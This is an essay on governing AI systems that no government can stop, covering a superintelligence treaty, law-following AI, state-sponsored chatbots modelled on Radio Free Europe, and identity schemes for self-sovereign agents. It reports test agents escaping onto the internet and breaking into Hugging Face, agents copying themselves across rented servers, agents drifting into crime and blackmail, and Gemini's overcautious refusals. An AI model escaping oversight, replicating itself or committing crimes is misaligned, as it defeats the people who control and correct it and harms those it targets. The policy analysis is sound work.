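A single haven could be enough to defeat a limit on the most dangerous AI, whereas a few havens are only a nuisance for most kinds of regulation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every cognitive task. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes such AI could cause human extinction. The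 treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues say the halt "must extend to all countries". They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their plan therefore includes sanctions on countries that stay out and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

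The charity's chatbot would not violate this treaty. It runs an existing model, which the treaty would still allow, and the nurse's computer is far below the chip limit. The threat comes from methods that more ambitious projects would develop. Covenant-72B was trained over the public internet. If a later project did the same at a dangerous scale, with fewer than 16 chips at each site, inspectors would have no large facility to find. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that the spread of hardware could make reliable monitoring impossible.

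Defenders have two good replies. First, a charity that evades only a neighbouring government's control still answers to its own government, which can join the treaty and enforce it. Second, a limit that covers every country needs the cooperation of governments that censor. The proposed treaty would begin with an executive council of the United States and China, so the Chinese government would help decide who may use large numbers of chips and which AI research is off limits. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan opens some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they expect less of it than on the current course. These replies work well as a defence of a chatbot that runs an existing model, but much less well for projects to train powerful new models beyond every government's reach, because such a project could defeat the treaty even if its makers meant well.

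### When the builders are wrong

A well-meaning developer can release a system that behaves in ways the developer never intended. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the working paper with the prison example, describes a case involving Google's Gemini in early 2024. Google had tuned its image generator to show a range of people, but users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got racially diverse ones, and the system refused to draw white couples. Google said the tuning had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had become far more cautious than intended. The company stopped the system from generating images of people while it worked on a fix. Volunteers with fewer staff and less testing should expect to make similar mistakes, and if they have given up control of their system, they cannot pause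 it.

Better testing would help only up to a point. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can say with certainty how an AI will act in situations unlike its training. Even a system that works perfectly at launch can go wrong later. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that the AI may change or "the world could change underneath it". For example, an antibiotic that a chatbot correctly recommends today will be the wrong choice once local bacteria become resistant to it.

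Defenders can point again to the threat against the director's relatives, which makes an override risky too. The builders therefore have to compare the risk of keeping an override with the risk of going without one. Let *p* be the probability that the system turns harmful and *H* the harm that an override would then prevent. Let *q* be the probability that somebody captures or misuses the override and *B* the benefit that users would then lose. The override is worth keeping if *pH* is greater than *qB*.

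For a chatbot that only answers questions, in a country with a ruthless police force, *qB* could be larger than *H*. The nurse can check its answers against her own training, which keeps *H* down. For an agent that earns money, copies itself and deals with strangers, *H* has no obvious upper limit. Builders can also reduce *q* without giving up control. For example, the charity could hand the override to trustees abroad and limit their powers, so that they could correct drug doses but not read conversations. This partial resistance is the defenders' best reply, but it is also a concession, because the trustees can stop the system.

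### Agents that obey the law by design

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order those actions. They call such agents "law-following AI" and contrast them with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever it serves their principal and they expect to get away with it. They think the case for requiring agents to be law-following is strongest when the agents exercise government power, and they are unsure where else the law should require it. Under their proposal, the law would impose duties directly on the agent without giving it the rights of a person. In a critical review, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) treats this separation of duties from personhood as the proposal's central innovation. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that some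 scholars at the Cambridge workshop worried the idea would draw attention away from developers.

A law-following agent would look up the relevant law, reason about whether an action was legal and perhaps predict how a court would rule. In hard cases it might consult a lawyer. Before a government could use an agent in a sensitive role, someone would have to demonstrate that it was law-following. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest AI chips that run only certified agents. In the working paper, they add that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent without proof of good behaviour. This could cut a self-sovereign agent off from many of its customers without anyone having to find its makers.

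If such agents were reliable, premise 2 of the symmetry argument would not hold for them, because they could comply with a fair court and refuse a censor. But O'Keefe and colleagues write that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an advanced agent will follow the law, and that these methods often fail in today's leading models. An agent that nobody can stop would therefore still be dangerous even if its makers had trained it to obey every court.

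The proposal also takes its authority from democracy. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that "in a republic" the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, and certainly more than the preferences of a few AI developers. They do not ask for perfect obedience and accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* goes further, citing Martin Luther King's civil disobedience as an example of how breaking the law can be morally desirable. It warns that AI systems that never resisted the law would create new and perhaps worse problems.

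Autocracies are the obvious difficulty for this case. The working paper acknowledges that an agent that strictly followed an autocracy's laws could report dissidents and prevent acts of resistance. Where citizens make the laws, such agents would help hold officials to them, but under an autocrat they might only strengthen "rule by law", the ruler's use of law as a tool. The working paper listed this problem among 13 open questions, but the published article lists ten and omits it. The omission matters here because a target state could use certified chips to keep out every chatbot that broke its censorship laws.

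Neither list covers what an agent should do when two countries' laws conflict, which is the charity's problem. The closest example in either is American federal courts, which sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would rule, but federal and state courts share a constitution. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* treats the choice of jurisdiction as a decision for the designers and says they should disclose it. If the charity's designers chose the target state's law, the chatbot would refuse to discuss contraception. If they chose their own country's law, it would discuss contraception and could still be called law-following.

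A treaty might be a less partisan choice. *Treaty-Following AI* explores agents that would refuse to violate a designated international agreement. The charity could designate the Covenant, which protects the patient's right to ask the question and also allows restrictions necessary for public health. But when the target state invoked public health against the chatbot, somebody would have to interpret the Covenant, and the state would have little reason to accept the charity's own interpretation.

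## The view that one state should answer for a system that evades another

On this middle view, evading a target state is acceptable only if a sponsor state answers for the system. A government would pay openly for the charity's chatbot, set rules for it by law and let its own courts hear complaints, rather than merely tolerate it. Censored people would get a service that their rulers cannot close, and the critics would get somebody to sue and a court that can stop the system.

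The target state and the users also each have to give something up. The target state's courts cannot enforce even a fair ruling about a lethal dose, so the view depends on the sponsor's courts being an adequate substitute. The users have to trust a foreign government that has its own reasons for wanting to reach them. Whether that trust is reasonable depends on how sponsor states behave, and the best evidence of that comes from Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, the American stations that Coin Center takes as a model for open AI.

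### From secret money to a public board

Radio Free Europe began broadcasting from West Germany in July 1950, first to Czechoslovakia and soon to other countries under Soviet control. Radio Liberation, later renamed Radio Liberty, followed in March 1953 with programmes for the Soviet Union itself. Voice of America (VOA), the US government's official station, mostly explained the United States to foreigners. The two new stations employed émigrés to report the domestic news that their listeners' own media left out.

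Both stations looked like private projects. Radio Free Europe had a public donation campaign, the Crusade for Freedom, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly supplied most of the money. The secrecy allowed Washington to disown a broadcast when another government complained. It also kept most of Congress from debating the stations and listeners from knowing who paid for them.

American media reported the CIA's role in Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty in 1967, and Senator Clifford Case described it in January 1971 when he proposed funding the stations openly. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to close them as relics of the Cold War. Congress kept them, took over the funding and in 1973 created the Board for International Broadcasting to distribute the money and supervise its use. The stations merged in 1976 into a private non-profit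 company, RFE/RL.

After 1973 American voters could look up what the stations cost, and senators could demand an explanation for a bad programme. Listeners in Prague gained much less. They now knew who was paying, which helped them judge the stations' bias, but they had no vote in the country that supervised the stations.

Open funding did not make the target states more willing to accept the broadcasts. Soviet engineers jammed Radio Liberty from its first days until November 1988 by transmitting noise on its frequencies. They paused jamming VOA and the BBC when relations improved, but never paused jamming Radio Liberty. In September 1986 Yegor Ligachev, a senior member of the Politburo, and Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, described the system in a secret memo to the party leadership. Long-range jammers covered about 30 per cent of Soviet territory with uneven results. Local jammers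 in 81 cities reached only about 30 kilometres, so people in the countryside could often hear the stations.

Western governments estimated that jamming cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, more than RFE/RL's whole budget. They were guessing and wanted jamming to look wasteful, but a network in 81 cities must have been expensive. A charity would have struggled to keep broadcasting against an opponent willing to spend that much. The United States could afford to for 35 years, which is a practical argument for having a state as sponsor.

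### What the firewall protects, and who can enforce it

An editorial firewall is a legal rule that bars the funding government from directing a broadcaster's content. The American version combines several rules. The International Broadcasting Act of 1994 requires the Secretary of State and the head of the broadcasting agency to respect the journalists' professional independence. The Voice of America (VOA) Charter, law since 1976, requires accurate, balanced and independent journalism, as The Washington Times (2026) summarises it. VOA has never been neutral about its sponsor, because the charter also requires it to present American policy clearly, along with responsible discussion of that policy.

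Congress funds the U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM), which runs VOA directly and gives grants to private broadcasters such as RFE/RL. The agency's chief executive needs the approval of the International Broadcasting Advisory Board to appoint or remove the head of any network. According to USAGM, the president appoints six of the board's members with the Senate's consent, and the Secretary of State holds the seventh seat. The board used its power when it authorised RFE/RL to make its acting president, Stephen Capus, permanent, according to USAGM's *International Broadcasting Advisory Board Approves Stephen Capus*.

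These rules let the government decide whether to have a Persian service, but not what the service reports about a strike in Tehran.

Congress can enforce the firewall by refusing money or rejecting a nominee. An inspector general can only investigate, report and recommend. A court can issue orders if someone with a legal right at stake sues, such as a dismissed director or a company that has lost its grant. In 2020, for example, Michael Pack, then the agency's chief executive, removed the heads of several networks and repealed a regulation that spelled out the firewall. That November, a federal judge ordered him to stop interfering in VOA's journalism.

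Foreign listeners are in the weakest position. VOA journalists argue in *Newhouse v. USAGM*, which is still before the courts, that the government is violating their listeners' free-speech rights as well as their own, according to *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* by Save VOA, which campaigns for the broadcaster. But the Supreme Court held in a 2020 foreign-aid case that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. A listener in Tehran therefore depends on American journalists to sue and on their interests matching hers.

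### The broadcasts to Hungary in 1956

Radio Free Europe's worst failure came while the CIA was still secretly funding it. Hungarians rose against their Soviet-backed government on 23 October 1956. Soviet troops crushed the revolt in early November, and about 2,500 Hungarians died. Many survivors believed the station had encouraged them to expect Western soldiers, who never came.

William Griffith, the station's political adviser, reviewed around 300 of its Hungarian programmes that December. Most had followed policy, but a few had broken it badly. One advised listeners on fighting tanks, and another implied that foreign help would come if the rebels set up a central military command. On 4 November, as Soviet forces attacked Budapest, a press review quoted a London newspaper's prediction that pressure on Washington to send military aid would become irresistible if the Hungarians held out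 for a few days. West Germany, which hosted the station, held its own inquiry. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer said that the broadcasts had not promised military help but that some remarks could have caused misunderstanding.

It is hard to know how many people fought longer because of the radio, since they had strong reasons of their own to fight. The station dismissed some staff and tightened its checks on scripts, but the Hungarians who had believed it received nothing.

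Defenders of the middle view can argue that Hungary shows the danger of covert funding, and that open supervision would have caught the bad scripts earlier. They may be right about the advice on tanks. The false hope is harder to blame on secrecy. Listeners took the station seriously partly because they believed the American government stood behind it, and open sponsorship would strengthen that belief. A user who asked a state-funded chatbot whether anyone would protect the marchers tomorrow might mistake a badly worded answer for a statement of the sponsor's intentions.

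The 1936 convention on broadcasting and peace anticipated part of this problem. It required its members to stop broadcasts from their territory that incited people elsewhere to acts against internal order, and to correct harmful false statements quickly. The United States never joined. A censor could easily have abused the first duty, but the duty to correct false statements would suit a chatbot well.

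### What happened when the sponsor turned against its broadcasters

The firewall is meant to stop a government from changing what its broadcasters report. But on 14 March 2025 President Trump signed an order to reduce USAGM itself to the minimum the law required. The agency placed VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz, and about 1,300 other employees on leave, and ended RFE/RL's grant. The White House said taxpayers would no longer pay for "radical propaganda", according to Euromaidan Press' *US reinstates funding for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty after court’s decision* (2025).

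RFE/RL sued and won several times. In March 2025 Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that the agency could not close the company "with one sentence of reasoning", as Michigan Public's *Judge freezes Trump plan to dismantle Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty* (2025) reports. The agency restored the grant but reserved the right to cancel it later. It then withheld April's money until RFE/RL accepted new conditions, which the company called unlawful and unworkable. Government lawyers described this as a contract dispute that belonged in another court. In a filing quoted by Fortune, RFE/RL's lawyers said the company had by then put 122 employees on unpaid leave and ended nearly all its contracts with freelance journalists.

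Lamberth ordered the agency to pay RFE/RL for April, and in July ordered it to pay for the rest of the financial year. He accepted that the government could negotiate new terms but found that it had not done so in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump dealt legal setback in effort to pull funding*. The European Union had meanwhile given RFE/RL €5.5 million to keep it from closing, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported. That money would have lasted roughly two weeks, since the company's grant for April was about $12 million.

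VOA's staff fared worse. In April 2025 Lamberth ordered the agency to bring them back, but an appeals court suspended that part of his order in May. By then the agency had reduced the workforce to what Michigan Public (2025) called "a token presence". In March 2026 Lamberth ruled that Kari Lake, who had led the cuts, had not validly served as acting chief executive. He also ruled that the dismantling of VOA was "arbitrary and capricious" and ordered the agency to bring back 1,042 employees, according to Michigan Public's *Judge orders 1,000 Voice of America staffers back to work* (2026). The government appealed within days, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Unsilencing Voice of America* (2026).

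The order did not restore the service. Save VOA reports that VOA worked in 49 languages before the shutdown and in eight by October 2026. That month, VOA resumed posting on its English website after nearly 19 months, but it did not resume broadcasting in English. Congress had given USAGM $653 million for the year, and in September Lamberth was still asking how much of it the agency had spent. The government now argues that parts of the litigation are moot because the agency has changed its policies since the shutdown.

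The firewall's clearest victory came on 10 November 2026, when a federal appeals court ruled unanimously that USAGM could not remove Abramowitz without the advisory board's approval. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (2026) welcomed the decision as a recognition that Congress had protected VOA from political pressure. But Trump had dismissed six of the board's seven members after returning to office in 2025 (Hoyt, *Lake not allowed to fire VOA director and 'ignore' congressional statute*, 2026). The seventh seat belongs to the Secretary of State. The court could not provide an independent board to decide whether to approve a removal.

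Trump has nominated Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, as the agency's permanent chief executive. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 12 to 9 on 1 December 2026 to send the nomination to the full Senate, according to its *Readout* (2026). Media Confidential's *Trump Nominates Sarah Rogers To Lead USAGM, VOA* (2026) reports that Rogers would also keep her present job. She would then be responsible both for advancing American foreign policy and for protecting journalists from it. Jeanne Shaheen, the committee's senior Democrat, said the nomination raised "serious concerns" about the firewall, according to the committee's *Ranking Member Shaheen Opening Remarks for Nominations Hearing* (2026).

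The administration's position is defensible. In *Statement of Sarah Rogers*, Rogers (2026) told the senators that a statutory minimum means doing what Congress has written into law, "no more and no less". She praised the broadcasters' work in closed societies and promised to rebuild language services where the country needs them. She also wants to restore audience research and reach people through short videos, podcasts and group chats. More generally, if voters are to control a foreign broadcasting service, they must be free to elect a government that wants a smaller one.

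That argument would be stronger if the agency had weighed what it was cutting. The State Department's inspector general found in September 2026 that the agency could not show it had sufficiently considered the costs and benefits, and that it had damaged functions Congress required of it. The agency made most of the cuts in one day. Lamberth first ordered the staff back within six weeks, but the appeals court suspended that order, and they waited until March 2026 for another. The appeal ruling on the director came 20 months after the cuts. A chatbot could disappear as quickly, and its users would have to wait for someone else to sue.

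### freedom.gov and the democratic target state

The same official who may soon run the broadcasters leads a project that applies the sponsor-state idea to the internet. *US plans online portal to bypass content bans in Europe and elsewhere* (Lewis, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026) reported in February that the State Department was developing a site, freedom.gov, that would let people see content their governments ban, including alleged hate speech and terrorist propaganda. Officials had discussed a VPN function that would make a user's traffic appear to come from the United States. One source said the site would not track what users did.

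Two sources told the reporters that State Department officials, including lawyers, had raised concerns about the plan, but neither source described the concerns. A department spokesperson denied that lawyers had raised any. The spokesperson also said the government had no circumvention programme specific to Europe, and called the spread of VPNs and similar tools a priority.

The site appears not to have launched. Sources had expected an unveiling at the Munich Security Conference in February. At the time of the report, the site displayed only a logo, a slogan and a log-in form. heise online's *Freedom.gov* later described an announcement in the visitor's language telling people to claim their right to free speech and "get ready". Eisendrath (2026), a fierce critic of the administration, wrote on 28 August in *Public diplomacy in the Trump era. All hate, all the time* that the portal had "yet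 to launch".

The administration argues that European rules suppress political opinion. American officials accuse the European Union of silencing right-wing politicians in Romania, Germany and France, and say its Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act limit free speech. The American constitution protects nearly all expression, including much that European states forbid. By this reasoning, blocking a post in Germany is objectionable for the same reason as blocking a newspaper in Iran.

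Human Rights Watch's *Trump's Selective War on Censorship* replies that European law makes platforms deal with illegal content and with risks to human rights, and that calling all of this censorship is wrong. The organisation accepts that there are legitimate rights-based criticisms of Europe's approach. Some European orders may well go beyond what Article 19 of the Covenant allows. Germany alone issued 482 removal orders in 2024 for material it considered to support or incite terrorism, and providers took down 16,771 pieces of content. A sponsor could examine a disputed order and publish reasons for defying it, but a general VPN would defeat the sound orders as well as the bad ones.

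Unlike Iranians, Europeans can also challenge an order in an independent court or vote to change the law. An American portal would let those who lose ignore the result. It is also unclear what Europeans would gain from the portal, since Lewis and colleagues could not identify any advantage over an ordinary commercial VPN.

The sponsor's own supervision also looks thin. RFE/RL had a separate company and a board between its journalists and the State Department, but a State Department official is running freedom.gov directly. The promise not to track users needs a means of checking it, and nobody has announced one. The department also plans to spend $4 million on right-wing media in Europe, part of at least $25 million for conservative causes there, according to *Trump administration plans $4 million for right-wing media in Europe, sources say* (Pamuk and Carsten, 2026). The department says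 the money will promote free speech and transatlantic ties. European governments will find it hard to believe that a portal from the same department has no political purpose.

Meanwhile the United States has cut support for people under harsher censorship. Earlier administrations helped fund VPNs and other tools for users in China, Iran, Russia, Myanmar and elsewhere. According to heise online, Trump ended USAGM's support for the Tor network and for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use for encryption. Human Rights Watch describes a digital rights group in South Asia that lost 45 per cent of its budget through the cuts and has kept its helpline for people at risk running "only for now".

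This doesn't rule out state sponsorship of circumvention. Earlier American funding reached people who had no court or election to turn to. But users who come to depend on a sponsor's tools can lose them when the sponsoring government decides to help a different group instead.

### What a sponsored chatbot would need

If a democracy with independent courts agreed to sponsor the medical and legal chatbot, it would first need a charter, a law that sets out the chatbot's purpose. The charter could require accurate answers and disclosure of the sponsor at the start of every conversation, and forbid calls to violence. Given what happened in Hungary, it should also forbid any suggestion that the sponsor will protect people who take a risk. It should leave out VOA's duty to present the sponsor's policies, because a patient asking about HIV treatment has no use for them. Charters are fairly durable.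 VOA's has survived every recent dispute, and lawyers still rely on the statutes around it, but it does not oblige anyone to keep VOA's forty-nine language services running.

The firewall would have to cover more than it does for radio. A monitor with a receiver can record everything a station broadcasts, but no outsider sees all of a chatbot's conversations. Officials could add one line to the chatbot's standing instructions telling it to avoid the sponsor's own scandals, and few users would notice. The law should bar officials from changing the instructions, the training material or the list of refused topics, and require the operator to publish every change. It should also keep officials from seeing users' questions, a protection that radio doesn't need because a station does not know who is listening. A dissident who remembers that the CIA first funded Radio Free Europe will reasonably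 wonder whether an intelligence agency reads the chat. The safest course is to keep no record of conversations.

An independent body has to safeguard these rules. The American model has proved fragile because the president could empty the board that was supposed to restrain the executive. A sponsor could let courts, universities and foreign medical bodies each appoint some of its board's members, and allow their removal only for misconduct. It could also have the board's powers pass to a judge if too few members remain.

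Published audits would show whether the chatbot kept to its charter. Auditors could ask it the same questions many times in each language, as Ablove and colleagues did with Chinese services, and compare its answers about the sponsor with its answers about the target state. Doctors could check a sample of the medical advice. Audits are easy to weaken because the operator usually pays for them from the budget that is under threat. Rogers, in promising to restore USAGM's research capacity, admitted that the agency has lost much of its ability to measure its audience. The inspector general published a damaging report, but 18 months after the cuts began.

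Broadcasting offers the least guidance on how to handle complaints. Users would need to be able to complain anonymously, in their own language, and through the same protected channel they use to reach the chatbot. An ombudsman in the sponsor state could order corrections within days and pay compensation from a reserved fund. The target state should be able to complain too. If its health ministry showed that the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, the ombudsman would order a correction. The ombudsman would refuse an objection to information about contraception and publish the refusal. Fair objections would then have some effect, but the target state could not shut the chatbot down. Foreign users would need an explicit statutory right to sue in the sponsor's courts, because the American experience suggests they would otherwise have none.

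Funding has been the weakest part of the broadcasting model. RFE/RL had a firewall, court rulings in its favour and money that Congress had already approved, yet it nearly shut down within three months because the agency could delay each payment. Several democracies could share the cost of the chatbot, or a sponsor could give it an endowment to last for years. Either would protect users from a change of government, but it would also weaken the control that made critics want a sponsor. A reasonable compromise might guarantee the budget for a few years while letting courts stop the chatbot for causing harm. The sponsor could also fund an open-weight version that people could keep if the service closed, though the sponsor could not correct those copies.

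## The view that such systems should be made traceable, not banned

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in 2026 that self-sovereign agents are coming whatever the law says. He disagrees with supporters, critics and advocates of a sponsor state, who all assume that somebody can decide whether an unstoppable AI system will exist. He wants the agents to be identifiable instead of illegal. Other researchers would govern the software the agents use, the markets they work in and the firms that rent them computers.

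### Why Ball would not ban them

Ball starts with an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents' parameters stayed on OpenAI's computers, so someone could have cut the power. Ball expects later agents to spread copies of themselves across machines rented from many companies. Some may escape during testing or ordinary commercial use. Others may be released on purpose, and Ball says he has met people who intend to do so.

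Running a large model costs money, so these agents will need an income. Ball expects some of them to do freelance work online, where competition would push their pay down to roughly their running costs. Crime can pay better, and he guesses that many will commit or assist it. For example, an agent could steal company data, or search datasets for embarrassing secrets and blackmail people with them. If governments banned every self-sovereign agent, honest businesses would have to turn away the lawful ones too, and crime would be the only work left. Ball compares this to the war on drugs, which in his view made the drug trade worse.

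An agent that loses its lawful income might also run out of money and stop, which is the aim of a ban. Ball's prediction about wages weakens his argument as well. If lawful work barely covers costs and crime pays well, an agent built to maximise its income has a reason to commit crimes even when lawful work is available. Qu, Zhao and colleagues warn in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that agents could drift into crime this way even if their makers meant no harm. Access to lawful work is therefore a weak incentive to obey the law unless an agent also loses something by breaking it.

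### Identifiers and blacklists

Ball proposes giving each agent a unique identifier that it keeps for as long as it exists, as an American keeps one Social Security number for life. When an agent acts for a person, everyone it deals with should be able to see that it belongs to that person, so people would need identifiers too. A self-sovereign agent would have its own identifier. Lawful agents could keep trading, but an agent that committed crimes would go on a blacklist. Legitimate businesses would then refuse to deal with it, and whoever held its money would freeze the funds.

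Ball leaves open whether the identifier should follow the individual agent or the model it runs on. If it follows the agent, a blacklisted agent could register a copy of itself under a new number. Blacklisting every self-sovereign agent that runs on the same model would prevent this, and Ball thinks it would give AI systems that do AI research a reason to make their successors behave well. But it would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong. For example, a self-sovereign version of the charity's chatbot could lose its hosts because fraudsters had used the same open-weight model.

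Ball insists that people must still be able to speak anonymously, though a website could verify that a writer is human without learning who they are. He would not let anonymous customers rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic DNA. He would also bar self-sovereign agents from buying property or operating machinery, at least by default, because he does not want them to buy the houses on his street and bulldoze them. An agent with a responsible human behind it could still operate machinery.

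The proposal does not settle whose criminal law would determine which agents are blacklisted. When the charity's chatbot explains contraception, it breaks the target state's law but no law at home. If every government could add agents to one shared list, censors could shut them down worldwide, which they cannot do today. Ball thinks a start-up or a non-profit might be best suited to run the system, with government as a partner, because Americans distrust federal identity schemes. A private operator would still have to choose which governments' requests to honour.

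### Rules built into the software

Hu and Rong would rely less on finding a responsible person, because either of the two gaps they describe is enough to defeat an order. They would build the rules into protocols, the shared technical standards that agents use to identify themselves, make payments and rent computers.

Some proponents of traceability borrow a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. A regulative rule governs something that people can already do, while a constitutive rule defines what counts as doing it. Suppose a government worries about anonymous agents renting computers. Under a regulative rule, it would order rental companies to check their customers and fine companies that did not. A constitutive rule would be part of the marketplace's software, which would not treat a request as a rental unless it came with a valid identifier. An anonymous agent's request would then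 fail without anyone having to catch the agent.

Two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain are early attempts at this approach. ERC-8004 creates registries of agents' identities, reputations and verified work, and customers who use them cannot find unregistered agents. ERC-8183 withholds payment until an evaluator approves the job, and it can also reject agents with poor reputations. Neither standard was in wide use when Hu and Rong wrote in May 2026. Because neither requires a person's name, both are safer for a dissident than Ball's system, but a fraud victim would learn which agent had cheated her and still have nobody to sue.

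People who write such rules gain power over everyone who uses the protocol, so Hu and Rong set four conditions. The first is legitimacy. Blockchain rules lack the legislative authority of a building code that requires fire exits, and votes among the holders of a project's digital tokens favour the rich. The second is contestability, which means that people can challenge and change the rules, for instance through an upgrade procedure or an expiry date. The third is transparency, which requires explaining the values and trade-offs in plain language as well as publishing the code. The fourth is non-domination, which means that no designer, wealthy token-holder or powerful operator can use the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others.

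Hu and Rong admit that no existing proposal satisfies all four, and some of them conflict in the charity's case. Making the protocol impossible to change protects the chatbot by removing a censor's reason to threaten the programmers, but it also makes mistakes permanent. Legitimacy looks hardest to achieve, because the users of a global protocol don't share a parliament.

Hu and Rong also worry that protocol designers will become an unaccountable elite and that agents will move to networks with looser rules. They think such moves are manageable because governments would deal with a small number of builders instead of countless anonymous agents. That is plausible as long as agents need the main networks to earn money. The nurse's offline copy doesn't need any network, so protocol rules would not expose her or correct a wrong dose.

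### Making it harder to run without people

Qu and colleagues suggest measures that do not depend on any one protocol. Hosting companies could watch for unusual patterns of automated renting. Online markets could impose costs or delays on fully automated participants, and sensitive services could require a test meant to tell people from machines. After harm occurs, authorities could freeze or seize the agent's funds, and people who materially enabled its deployment or benefited from it could remain liable. A court might also treat an agent as a limited legal entity that must carry insurance. Qu and colleagues oppose full legal personhood because an agent's makers could use it to shift blame onto the software.

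Two conditions in their paper show what these measures would have to achieve. An agent can support itself when

E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is the cost of the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Its line of copies can survive when it starts new copies faster than others shut them down. Extra charges raise C, and monitoring speeds up the shutdowns. For example, an agent that earns $40 a day and costs $35 to run would lose money if markets charged it another $10 a day.

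But a successful thief can pay the charge more easily than a medical chatbot that gives its answers away. An agent with money can also get around a human check by hiring a human. Qu and colleagues mention a platform, RentaHuman, on which agents already hire people for physical tasks. These measures would probably reduce the number of self-sovereign agents, but those that remain might be the most profitable rather than the most useful.

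### The dissident behind the agent

An identity system that helps the police trace a fraudster can also help them trace a dissident. Ball's protection for anonymous speech would not prevent this. It would cover an activist's post about police violence, but not the agent that researched the post, paid for the website and wrote to journalists, because Ball wants everyone who deals with an agent to see whose it is. The Human Rights Foundation trains activists to use agents for this sort of work.

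Engineers are already discussing how to identify agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes this as a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and asks what identification will mean for the people agents act for. Identification may also be less useful than it looks because, as Reyzelman (2026) points out in *Intent, Not Identity*, a website can learn from an identifier which agent is asking for access, but not whether to grant it.

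China has introduced seven national standards for how AI agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and use tools, according to Li (2026) in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*. By July 2026 more than 2,000 agents had unique, traceable identity codes, according to 央视新闻's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). The stated aims are commercial, and Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, mentions lower costs, better security and wider business adoption, but police could use the codes too.

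### Splitting the secret between two agencies

One Chinese project tries to make agents traceable without revealing their owners to everyone. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) call the method "split-knowledge binding" in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They are insiders, because He's company helped build the system and owns part of the venture that runs it, and the co-authors work for the state bodies involved.

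A user first proves her identity to the Ministry of Public Security, partly through a face scan. The ministry confirms to a second agency, the State Information Center, that she is a real person and gives it a reference number in place of her name. The center links that number to her agent and issues a credential. The agent can then prove to a website that it acts for a verified person without revealing who she is. The table shows which information each party holds.

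| Body | What it holds | What it does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The name behind each reference number | Which agents belong to that person |
| State Information Center | The agents behind each reference number | The person's name |
| China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) | Each agent's public address | Names and reference numbers |
| A website the agent uses | The agent's address and a record of its requests | Names and reference numbers |

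A legal authority traces an agent by ordering the State Information Center to hand over the reference number, then ordering the ministry to match it to a name. This is better than a single database because a company has no names to sell, a thief who breaks into one agency gets only half of the link, and each trace should leave records in two places.

The protection fails against a government that commands both agencies, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Only law and policy prevent an improper trace; there is no technical barrier. Neither agency tells the person traced, and no oversight body can currently combine the two sets of records to check for abuse. He and colleagues include a critic's summary: "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". If two independent bodies each gave in to one improper demand in ten, both would give in to about one in a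 hundred. If a single government commands both, the figure is closer to one in ten, because the second body is unlikely to refuse what the first has accepted.

The barrier may be lower still for the police. He et al. allow law enforcement to carry out traces, and the ministry that holds the names also runs the police. An officer looking for a dissident might therefore need the cooperation of only one other agency. That agency can already group all of one person's agents into a single profile without knowing the person's name. It can also revoke the agents' credentials when an authorised government body asks, which cuts them off from services that require credentials. He et al. have not settled which bodies may ask or whether the owner can appeal.

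Criminals can avoid being traced by paying a stranger to pass the face scan once, then linking any number of agents to the stranger's identity. Dissidents may find this harder to do. He and colleagues expect a black market in such identities, since every other real-name system has produced one.

Registration is voluntary under present law, but an unregistered agent becomes less useful as more services require a credential. Services could also require a different credential. In October, CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud launched another identity platform for agents, which relies on internet addresses, certificates and a tamper-proof log, according to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026). The split protects a user only where services accept it and don't ask for anything more revealing.

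He and colleagues compare their design with two others. In one, users hold their own credentials and choose what to disclose, but a wrongdoer could then disclose nothing. In the other, a trace requires cryptographic keys from several parties. They concede that this would resist abuse better, although a state would probably appoint those parties too. They argue that a country should not use a system like theirs unless its courts can restrain the tracing authority, but they decline to say whether China meets this condition. The Chinese regulator removed Maple AI, citing its capacity for social mobilisation, which gives users little reason to assume that China does.

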